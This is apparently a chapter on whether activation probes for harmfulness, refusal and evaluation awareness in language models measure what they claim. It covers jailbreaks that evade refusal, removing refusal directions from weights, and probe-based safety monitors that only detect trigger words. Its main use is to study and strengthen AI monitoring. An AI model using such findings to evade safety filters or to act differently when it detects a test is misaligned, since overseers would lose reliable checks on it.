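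Unsafe answers are the hardest property to isolate. Ordinary training data contain almost no unsafe answers, so a probe trained on that data has little chance to learn what one looks like. Even with all four combinations, a score that subtracted refusal from harmfulness would rank answered harmful requests highest without using any information about the answers. The informative cases are exceptions to the table, such as when a model complies with a request for a bomb recipe but writes nonsense, or recommends a dangerous dose to someone with a headache. Arditi and colleagues allowed for the first kind of exception by scoring each output twice, once by checking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and once by using a separate model to judge whether the text was safe. A later section describes an audit in which separate probes are trained for requests and answers.

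Examples of the two rarer combinations take some effort to collect. XSTest, a hand-written collection, has 250 safe prompts containing words that often appear in unsafe ones, and some models refuse a number of these. Another source would be harmless requests that the model refuses because it can't carry them out, since these need not contain alarming words. Many researchers still use the ordinary contrast between harmful and harmless requests. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes its refusal direction from 450 AdvBench requests and 450 Alpaca instructions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not, all from BeaverTails. These labels are closer to refusal, but if the model mostly refuses the worst requests in the collection, the two groups still differ in harmfulness.

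Researchers also have to sort the requests again for each model, because even similar models can differ in which requests they refuse. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same kind of safety training and collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They compared how often pairs of models failed to refuse each prompt. The correlation was 0.984 for models built on the same pretraining run, and 0.811 for models that shared only the data and whose pretraining started from different random seeds. Researchers can use these differences to validate scores. If one model refuses a harmful request and a similar model answers it, a score for harmful requests should be high in both, while a refusal score should be high only in the model that refuses.

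### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used all four combinations. They started from the observation that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template's closing markers are missing. The model processes the whole request before it reaches these markers, which suggests that something needed for refusal happens at the markers themselves. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the full prompt, which belongs to the template.

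At both the last token of the instruction and the last token of the prompt, Zhao and colleagues formed one cluster of activations from refused harmful requests and another from answered harmless ones. They then checked which cluster was closer to the harmful requests the model had mistakenly answered and the harmless ones it had mistakenly refused. None of these requests were jailbreaks. At the last token of the instruction, the answered harmful requests lay closer to the harmful cluster, and the refused harmless requests lay closer to the harmless one. At the last token of the prompt, both lay closer to the cluster that had met with the same response. The researchers also examined neighbouring tokens, but both kinds of mistake were grouped by harmfulness in every model only at the last token of the instruction.

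This is better evidence than a high AUROC on the ordinary contrast, because a score that tracked only refusal would have put the mistakes in the wrong clusters at the instruction token. Other explanations are still possible, since answered harmful requests may resemble refused ones in topic or style, and the last token can differ for trivial reasons. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that AdvBench requests always end in a full stop while Alpaca instructions almost never do, so a probe at that position could succeed by detecting punctuation.

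The evidence that the later position reflects refusal is even weaker. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* itself raises the possibility that the clusters there are still based on harmfulness, and that the model refuses some harmless requests because it misclassifies them as harmful. Those requests would then lie among the harmful ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) applied the method of Arditi and colleagues and found that wrongly refused harmless requests overlapped with requests the model had answered. This is hard to reconcile with the clustering, because the method uses the template tokens, where these requests would be expected to lie among the refused ones.

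### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues next computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. This result is consistent with the first direction making a request seem harmful and the second triggering refusal directly, but also with both doing the same thing.

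Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama2. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar value, 0.16, for GPT-OSS. The paper's harmfulness direction came from closely matched pairs of requests, and the mean scores of harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart.

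A low cosine is weak evidence that two scores measure different things. The correlation between scores along the directions *u* and *v* is

*u*ᵀ Σ *v* / √(*u*ᵀ Σ *u* × *v*ᵀ Σ *v*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of activation coordinates varies together. If *u* is (1, 0) and *v* is (0, 1), their cosine is 0. But if the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9 across requests, so do the two scores. Nor is 0.1 as close to nothing as it sounds, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size.

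Directions computed from the same labels can be far apart, so a large angle alone doesn't show that two directions measure different constructs. Llorente-Saguer computed directions from the same harmful and harmless requests in two ways, once from the last token of the prompt and once from the highest value that each coordinate reached at any token. The directions were about 73 degrees apart on average (a cosine of about 0.3), yet each still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.9 when applied to activations extracted the other way.

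The reply inversion task gets around this problem by making the two interpretations predict opposite replies. Zhao and colleagues put each request into a sentence about what a user wants and added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmful request, the correct reply is now a word that usually begins a compliant answer, and for a harmless one it is a word that usually goes with refusal. The typical results were:

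| Request | Without steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The cake request gives the main evidence about the harmfulness direction. Adding the direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", but the reply should have stayed "No" if the direction only triggered refusal. Adding it also makes the model refuse ordinary requests, which shouldn't happen if it only made the model more agreeable. An effect on how the model classifies requests explains both results.

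The bomb request is a more informative test of the refusal direction than the cake question. The model answers "No" to the cake question with or without the direction, so that result can't show whether the steering had any effect. Adding the direction changes the answer to the bomb request from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction that made requests seem more harmful would have left the answer as "Certainly".

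This is strong discriminant evidence that harmfulness is separate from refusal, but not that it is separate from everything else, because a direction for alarming subject matter could also turn the reply about the cake into "Certainly". Researchers could ask steered models unrelated questions that take the same two replies, such as whether the request mentions a sport. This would show whether the effect is specific to harm. A later section covers the general limits of steering as evidence.

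### Whether "No" is a refusal

A reader of the authors' online post about the paper questioned the other half of the result, that the refusal direction controls refusal. The refusal rate was the share of replies containing stock refusal phrases in the ordinary steering experiment, but the share of "No" replies in the inversion task. A model that replies "No" when asked whether a cake recipe could cause harm has answered the question rather than declined to answer it. The reader argued that if the refusal direction mostly produces "No" here, it has failed to produce a refusal. The reader accepted that the harmfulness direction still behaved differently from the refusal direction.

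The authors confirmed that they had counted "No" replies, and said that they had restricted the model to two replies so that the directions would have opposite effects. They described "refusal direction" as a functional name. They thought the direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely, and that its effect depends on the context. They also considered it an open question whether models represent the idea of declining to answer or only produce refusal words. They expected that without the restriction to two replies, the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still say something like "No".

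Much of the objection is accepted in the reply, and this changes what the refusal direction can be said to measure. A score along it may rise whenever the model is about to say "No", including when "No" is a helpful and correct answer. A researcher could test this by giving the model harmless factual questions whose correct answer is "No" and checking whether the score stays low. The objection does less to weaken the case for the harmfulness direction, because that case rests on the change to "Certainly", which is clearly not a refusal.

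### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness clusters to build a filter, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether the model's activation lies closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model trained to detect unsafe text, on five types of prompt. Three were jailbreaks that had succeeded against the model using persuasion, prompt templates, or adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text appended to a request to prevent refusal. The other two were plain harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused.

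Latent Guard's clearest advantages were on persuasion prompts and on harmless requests that the model had refused. With Qwen2, it classified 75 per cent of persuasion prompts correctly, against 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3. Zhao and colleagues describe its performance as comparable or better across the jailbreak methods as a whole. The persuasion figure alone is weak evidence, because a filter that flagged every request would catch all of those prompts. Such a filter would misclassify every refused harmless request, so Latent Guard's results on those requests rule out that explanation.

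These results also fit the finding that jailbreaks lower the two scores unequally. Jailbreaks moved the activations at the end of the prompt towards the cluster of answered requests, but for some types of jailbreak, the activations at the end of the instruction stayed well within the harmful cluster. A filter based on harmfulness could catch those jailbreaks, which a filter based on refusal would miss.

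Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, outperforms Latent Guard on plainly worded requests. Llorente-Saguer tested both filters on direct harmful requests and on harmless prompts that included XSTest's safe ones. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.994 and Latent Guard 0.959. The gap is wider when only 1 per cent of harmless prompts may be flagged. Llama Guard 3 then detects 93 per cent of harmful requests and Latent Guard 58 per cent. The advantage that Zhao and colleagues found for Latent Guard is therefore limited to prompts chosen because the model had handled them wrongly, and a developer who expects mostly direct requests would do better with Llama Guard 3.

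Latent Guard also passes a test that a refusal score would fail, because its harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests. Llorente-Saguer found the same with his own probes in models whose refusal direction others had removed from the weights, using the method of Arditi and colleagues. In four model families, the probes' AUROC for harmful requests stayed within 0.003 of its value in the unmodified chat model. It was also high in base models, which have not gone through chat training.

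These results rule out refusal as the source of the separation. However, a list of trigger words would pass the same test, because changing a model's weights does not change the words in the request.

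## Whether the score depends on the measurer's choices

Zhao and colleagues computed their harmfulness direction from particular requests, at a particular token, with particular code. Another competent researcher would have made some of these choices differently. If different choices change the scores a lot, the scores partly measure the researcher's choices. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues began to develop in the 1960s, estimates how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from each choice.

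### Dividing up the variance

In this theory, the object of measurement is whatever the scores should tell apart. For a filter, this is the request, and for an index that grades whole models, such as the AQI, it is the model. A facet is any aspect of the measurement that another researcher could reasonably have chosen differently, such as the wrapper, the test items or the implementation (the details of the code).

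To compare models, a researcher scores every model with every wrapper on every block of test items. Suppose model A scores 0.20 with one wrapper and 0.10 with another, while model B scores 0.10 and 0.20. The models have the same average, but a study with only one wrapper would find a difference of 0.10 between them. This variation comes from the model-by-wrapper interaction. If the second wrapper had instead raised both scores by 0.05, the models would have kept their order, and the variation would come from the wrapper alone.

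The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², indicates how well a ranking of the models would hold up with other wrappers and items. For an average over *k* wrappers and *n* item blocks, Noël gives it as

Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mw)/*k* + σ²(mi)/*n* + σ²(res)/(*kn*)]

where

- σ²(m) is the variance between the models' average scores over all wrappers and items
- σ²(mw) is the model-by-wrapper variance, which is large if different wrappers favour different models
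- σ²(mi) is the model-by-item variance, which is large if different test items favour different models
- σ²(res) is the residual, which covers everything else that changes the models' order.

The coefficient lies between 0 and 1, and researchers conventionally aim for 0.80. A stricter coefficient, Φ, also counts as error any variation that raises or lowers all models' scores together. Φ is the right one to use when the level of a score matters, such as when a developer applies a fixed threshold.

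Suppose σ²(m) is 1, σ²(mw) is 4, σ²(mi) is 0.5 and σ²(res) is 1. With one wrapper and one block of items, the coefficient is 1/(1 + 4 + 0.5 + 1), or about 0.15. Other designs give these values:

| Wrappers (*k*) | Item blocks (*n*) | Error variance | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.15 | 0.19 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 4 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
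| 21 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

More items barely help, because the largest source of error, the model-by-wrapper variance of 4, shrinks only when the researcher adds wrappers.

A study with one wrapper can't detect this problem, because the model-by-wrapper variance looks like a real difference between models. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, calls this "the problem of one". In the example, a researcher with one wrapper and ten item blocks would calculate a reliability of (1 + 4)/(1 + 4 + 0.05 + 0.1), or 0.97, although the coefficient across wrappers is 0.19. The 0.97 is correct for the narrower claim that the scores rank the models consistently with this one wrapper.

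The result also depends on which wrappers the measurer treats as interchangeable. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to grade learners' English, Kishore (2026) argues that a rewording that changes what is being measured is a different instrument. Including such rewordings inflates the error, and using only near-identical ones hides it.

### Thirty-six wrappers around identical tasks

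Noël applied the theory to probes for evaluation awareness, after two studies had produced conflicting results on whether this awareness grows with model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that it rose with model size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Manek (2026) found in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* that it fell with size in the Gemma 2 family and followed no steady trend in Qwen 2.5.

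Noël computed a direction by placing tasks in prompts that announce a test and in prompts that describe ordinary use, then taking the difference between the two sets' mean activations. There were six framings of each kind. One evaluation framing describes a trial under live human supervision, and the deployment framings include a private chat and an agent halfway through a user's job. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gave 36 combinations, and the task text was identical in all of them.

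Noël then tested each direction on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels them as testing or deployment. A model's score is the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer. The vertical bars remove the sign, so an AUROC of 0.3 counts the same as one of 0.7. The main comparison used four sizes of Qwen2.5. These three wrappers share the supervised-trial framing and differ only in the deployment framing:

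| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first framing would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with model size, but would conclude the opposite with the last framing. Across all 36 wrappers, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive for 21 and negative for 15.

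Correlations over four points vary a lot by chance. Each of the six evaluation framings produced both positive and negative correlations, depending on the deployment framing, but if each sign were random with equal odds, all six would still do so about 83 per cent of the time. Noël therefore split the test prompts into random halves 20 times and computed each wrapper's trend separately on each half. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.776, which implies a reliability of 2 × 0.776/(1 + 0.776), or 0.874, for the full set. A wrapper's trend is therefore fairly stable when the test prompts change, but it could still differ for another four models of the same sizes, because both halves used the same models.

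Differences between models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. With one wrapper and one sample of items, the usual design, Eρ² was 0.018 and Φ was 0.014. The model-by-wrapper variance was 13.4 times the model-by-item variance, so unlimited test items would raise Eρ² only to 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541. About nine wrappers would be enough for an Eρ² of 0.80 if the models differed as much as the published scores suggest, but Noël measured much smaller differences.

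The 36 wrappers are also not independent, because each framing appears in six of them. Treating them as independent gives a coefficient of 0.629 for the average over all 36. Accounting for the shared framings lowers it to 0.257.

The directions also varied with the wrapper. Across ten models from four families, directions computed with the same wrapper from different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different wrappers had a cosine similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Directions this far apart can still give similar scores, so the changes in the models' order are stronger evidence that the score depends on the wrapper.

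The value of 0.9995 is partly due to the design. Both sides of the contrast contain the same task, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the task's effect, and a single task was enough to recover the direction with a cosine of 0.9925. In the contrast set that Manek released, the items differ in wording, and a single item gave a cosine of only 0.138.

### Implementation choices and the content-free floor

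Noël also wrote 12 versions of the scoring code, all consistent with the same published description, and treated the implementation as another facet. The implementation was the largest source of variance, at 27.5 per cent. With the implementation fixed, Eρ² was 0.526, but it fell to 0.041 when the ranking also had to hold across implementations. During the project, a change in the line-break characters altered how the models split the prompts into tokens, which reversed the sign of a main result.

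A direction with no relevant content also scores above zero, because its AUROC will differ from 0.5 by chance at most layers and the score keeps the largest difference. The test prompts make high scores even more likely. The prompts labelled "testing" are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while those labelled "deployment" are real user requests. A classifier that only counts words separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. They differ in so many ways that even an arbitrary direction tends to separate them somewhat.

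Noël estimated this content-free floor by adapting a control task, a method that the next section explains. Manek's contrast set pairs each question with two possible answers, which give the activations *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, and the published direction is the average of *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ. Noël instead computed

*d* = (1/*N*) Σ *s*ᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of questions and each *s*ᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. The random signs remove the information about which answer indicates an evaluation, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. Repeating this 200 times gives the floor's average and standard deviation.

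Across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt formats, the average floor was between 70 and 116 per cent of the score Manek published. One model's score exceeded its floor by two standard deviations with the first format, and two other models' scores did with the second. For the 7B model, the published score of 0.190 was below the floor in both formats (0.220 and 0.203).

The floor comparison is the only part of the study that Noël repeated on harmful and harmless instructions, using those of Arditi and colleagues. The score exceeded the floor by two standard deviations in only three of 11 combinations of a model with either evaluation awareness or refusal. But the real directions separated the instructions almost perfectly, and the score can't exceed 0.5, so this result doesn't show that directions computed from harmful and harmless instructions carry no information. If the floor averaged 0.45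 with a standard deviation of 0.03, even a perfect direction would be only 1.7 standard deviations above it. A fairer comparison would need instructions that are harder to separate, so that a good direction has room to outperform a scrambled one.

### The reanalysis of two studies

The trend Chaudhary and colleagues reported remained after the one correction Noël could apply. Taking the best of many layers raises every score, and larger models often have more layers to choose from, so this selection alone could produce a trend. Subtracting its effect lowered the correlation between score and size only from 0.600 to 0.561. The correction doesn't test whether the trend would hold with a different wrapper or exceed the content-free floor, because either test would require running all 15 models again.

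Manek's main finding was that the layer with the highest AUROC moves from late to early as models grow. In Qwen 2.5, it was 97 per cent of the way through the 3B model but only 3 per cent of the way through the 32B model. Noël found that many layers have nearly the same AUROC, so small changes in the data can change which one is highest. Resampling the test prompts moved the best layer across 26 per cent of the model's layers in the median case and 83 per cent in the worst. The location may really shift with model size, but a single best layer per model is too imprecise a measure to establish that.

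Noël attributes the disagreement about size to the wrapper, because both published correlations lie within the range that the 36 wrappers produced. Wrappers can therefore cause such a disagreement, but they may not have caused this one. Both studies describe a contrast set of 203 items, apparently the same one, so the contrast set seems a less likely cause than other differences between the studies. The choice of models could have contributed, since the studies shared only the Gemma and Llama families and used different generations of each. Implementation details could also have contributed. Chaudhary and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B had a substantially higher peak AUROC with its default chat template than with two alternatives. Noël also found two released score files in which layers and test items seemed to have been swapped, and whether the published trend is positive or negative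 depends on which arrangement is right.

Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models, whose scores didn't rise with size, because they suspected these models had seen benchmark data during training. Such exposure should affect a model's score with any wrapper. In Noël's experiment, small Qwen models outscored large ones with 18 of the 36 wrappers, so high scores for small models with only one wrapper aren't enough to identify the cause.

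### Extending the design to harmfulness

Noël's variance estimates come from four models in one family, too few to estimate the differences between models precisely. Two further families gave different magnitudes, although the correlation with size again took both signs:

| Family | Sizes | Range of correlations | Model's share of variance | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 0.8% | 0.012 |
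| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 13.1% | 0.263 |

(The coefficient for Qwen2.5 differs slightly from the earlier 0.018 because Noël used another calculation to make the three families comparable.)

The wrappers were also deliberately varied. By Kishore's criterion, some of them may be different instruments, since a private chat and an automated job differ in more than the form of deployment. Noël replies that the published correlations lie within the same range, and that researchers currently have no established way to choose a wrapper. This is a fair defence of varying the wrapper, but it doesn't show that the wrapper effect would be the same size elsewhere, least of all for a different construct.

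Directions related to harmful requests may be steadier. *RAS* (2026), which proposes a refusal-based safety measure, reports an average cosine of 0.939 between refusal directions computed from five prompt sets in a Llama model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a cosine of 0.96 between a reference refusal direction and directions computed from small random subsets of the data. But directions computed from harmless requests alone, by comparing those the model refused with those it answered, had a cosine of only about 0.15 with the reference. The direction therefore depended much more on the contrast used to compute it than on the particular examples. Neither result measures the effect of crossed wrappers.

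Many harmfulness directions come from contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, without a wrapper around either. For these directions, researchers can vary the prompt collection. To test wrappers as well, a researcher could place identical tasks in several statements of harmful intent and several of harmless purpose. For example, a question about a drug's lethal dose could come from someone planning a poisoning or from a nurse checking a prescription. The researcher would compute a direction for every pairing of a harmful statement with a harmless one, in many models of different sizes and families, then use each direction to score requests whose wording doesn't reveal whether they are harmful.

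*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) includes a control that such a study could use. Its probes for malicious inputs, tested in three models and on 13 benchmarks, use the activations at the last token of a suffix appended to each prompt. One suffix concerns intent, and another of the same length has no relevant content, so comparing them separates the effect of the suffix's meaning from the effect of adding text. Estimating the model-by-wrapper variance would also require several suffixes with the same meaning.

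The analysis also has to match how the score will be used. A researcher validating a grade for whole models needs the share of the variance that comes from differences between models, while one validating a filter needs the share that comes from differences between requests within one model. A filter could rank requests consistently across wrappers even if the order of the models' grades changed from one wrapper to another, because requests may differ in harmfulness far more than models differ in their grades.

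### Batch size and numerical precision

Activations can also change slightly when the wrapper, items and code stay the same. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, if each sum is rounded to three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 0.4s first and then adding their sum to 100 gives 101. The batch size, the number of texts processed at once, can change that order, and the numerical format determines how coarse the rounding is.

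Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on probes for film-review sentiment and text-message spam. The experiment covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and three numerical formats, one with 32 bits and two with 16. Khatri trained 768 probes, each under one configuration, and tested them under the others. The share of individual verdicts that changed between two configurations depended on which token the probe read:

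| Token | All texts | Same generated tokens | Different generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Accuracy at the last prompt token never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. When Khatri used the 32-bit format and changed only the batch size, none of the 201,960 verdicts changed at any position.

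Probes that read the model's answer are less stable mainly because rounding can change the answer. If two possible next tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can determine which one the model picks, and the text that follows changes too. In the coarser of the two 16-bit formats, changing only the batch size gave a different 20th token for 25 per cent of texts. At that token, 2.76 per cent of verdicts changed, but accuracy changed by only 0.31 points because the verdicts that became correct mostly offset those that became wrong. Someone auditing a monitor should therefore compare individual verdicts as well as accuracy.

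These probes did not measure harmfulness, and Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because more texts lie close to their thresholds. Khatri trained each probe only once, so we can't compare these shifts with the effect of retraining from a different random seed. Still, for scores computed from the prompt, numerical noise seems to matter much less than the choice of wrapper or implementation.

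### Reliable scores that measure the wrong thing

The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², counts any stable difference between the objects of measurement as signal, whatever causes it. Suppose a harmfulness score for requests responds to violent vocabulary with every wrapper. Differences in vocabulary then increase the variance between requests, which is the numerator of Eρ², and make the score look more reliable. Averaging over more wrappers reduces the effect of the wrappers on the score but not the effect of vocabulary.

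Kishore demonstrates this with simulated grades for 120 written requests by learners of English, with a deliberate bias towards long answers. The average grade over four prompts and three models had a reliability (Eρ²) of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the average human grade. But on the scale from 0 to 5, the models' grades rose 0.23 points more than the human grades for each standard deviation of extra length. The checks of reliability and agreement with humans did not reveal this bias, but a direct test for length did.

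Noël found a similar problem in real data. Subtracting the content-free floor from each score and dividing by the floor's standard deviation ranked models more consistently, raising Eρ² across seven models from 0.123 to 0.484. In the main comparison of four models, however, two had average scores below the floor, so the corrected ranking partly reflected how far their directions scored below arbitrary ones.

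## Whether the score only reads wording and format

A score that responds to violent words, to sentence form or to the dataset a text came from can be highly reliable, so researchers have to test for such surface cues directly. They have several controls, each of which rules out a different explanation for a high AUROC:

| Control | What the researcher does | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
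| Permuted labels | Shuffles the labels and retrains the probe | Chance and overfitting |
| Control task | Gives each word or each source a random label | A probe flexible enough to memorise any labels |
| Text-only classifier | Trains on word counts instead of activations | Simple cues that are sufficient by themselves |
| Untrained network | Repeats the analysis on a model with random weights | Information already present in the input |
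| Minimal pairs | Compares harmful and harmless texts that share their alarming words | Those words as the explanation |
| Deletion | Removes a suspicious passage | Dependence on that passage |
| Unseen source | Tests on a dataset that played no part in training | Quirks of the training datasets |

### Permuted labels and control tasks

To permute the labels, a researcher shuffles "harmful" and "harmless" at random among the texts, then trains and tests the probe again. The AUROC should now be close to 0.5, and repeating the shuffle shows how far chance alone can raise it. Noël's content-free floor applies the same idea to a score for evaluation awareness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in research on model internals, gives the p-value for such tests as

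*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

where *B* is the number of randomised runs and *k* is how many of them score at least as high as the real one. With 20 runs, *p* can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048.

A probe that detects only trigger words easily passes the shuffled-label test. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the words as well as to harm, so the AUROC drops to 0.5 with shuffled labels while staying near 1 with the real ones.

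Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a different control for probes that predict grammatical categories. They gave every distinct word a random category, which it keeps wherever it occurs. If "dog" draws category 17, every "dog" in the corpus is a 17. Since these labels follow no rule, a probe can only memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real categories minus accuracy on the random ones. For activations from ELMo, an early language model, they found:

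| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest one can learn nearly any labelling of words, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

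Low selectivity can reflect the activations as well as the probe, which is a weakness in the measure. If activations identify each word clearly, they make random word labels easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.5 per cent on a control task and therefore looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

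Researchers can adapt control tasks to other cues. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

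For a harmfulness probe, the equivalent is to shuffle the labels within each source dataset. If all the harmful requests come from AdvBench and all the harmless ones from Alpaca, every text from a given source has the same label, so shuffling changes nothing, and no analysis of those data alone can separate harmfulness from source.

### Classifiers that see only the text

A bag-of-words classifier counts the words in a text, ignoring their order, and learns a weight for each word. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that such classifiers had AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00 on 14 public safety datasets. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 could therefore be much better than a bag-of-words classifier on one of these datasets and worse on another.

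*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes reporting probe results relative to a floor, which is the best score that a set of simple classifiers can reach from the text alone. Calculating the floor doesn't require the language model, so readers can do it for any published probe whose texts, labels and data splits are public.

If a text-only classifier does as well as a probe, that doesn't show whether the probe detects anything more than the classifier does, as with the trigger-word list in the first section. If the probe does better, that is only limited evidence that it detects more than wording and format. A model computes its activations from the text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could reproduce any activation score. The comparison shows only whether simple cues are enough to match the probe.

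These cues can also be features such as an answer's length, format or completeness. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), which studies correctness rather than harmfulness, compares probes with a classifier that uses ten such features of the visible answer. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 on new data under the strict definition of correctness, and the probe had 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, so wrong answers were easy to recognise by their appearance.

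The labels in that study mattered too. When the researchers used keyword overlap to decide which answers were correct, the probe (0.856) almost matched the ten features (0.870). Keyword labels depend partly on an answer's wording, so anything correlated with the wording predicts them. A harmfulness dataset labelled by keyword matching would favour a trigger-word probe in the same way.

### The experiments in *False Sense of Security*

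Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case against harmfulness probes in *False Sense of Security*. They studied seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine (another simple classifier) on the last layer's activation at the last token. Accuracy always exceeded 98 per cent when the training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, one malicious and one benign.

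They then trained probes on Alpaca and one malicious dataset, and tested them on three datasets that the probes had not seen. Four of the 14 combinations of model and training data were:

| Model | Malicious training data | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTails | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
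| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTails | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The probes missed most of the harmful requests in every combination. Larger models did no better, and choosing another layer or using a model without chat training did not solve the problem either.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate how much more common each word or short phrase is in malicious prompts than in benign ones. On test prompts from the training datasets, these classifiers were 84 to 100 per cent accurate, mostly above 95. The probes' 98 per cent accuracy is therefore weak evidence that they detect anything beyond phrasing.

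Next, GPT-4o rewrote the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure and length, turning "How to make a bomb", for example, into "How to make a bread". The probes had trained on the original malicious dataset, and they classified most of the harmless rewrites as malicious. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites to change their phrasing but not their harmless meaning, and the probes mostly classified the new versions correctly. The accuracies for AdvBench were:

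| Model | Harmful originals | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

Wang and colleagues ran the probes on the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, and the probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of these prompts as harmful. They conclude that the probes had learned instructional patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

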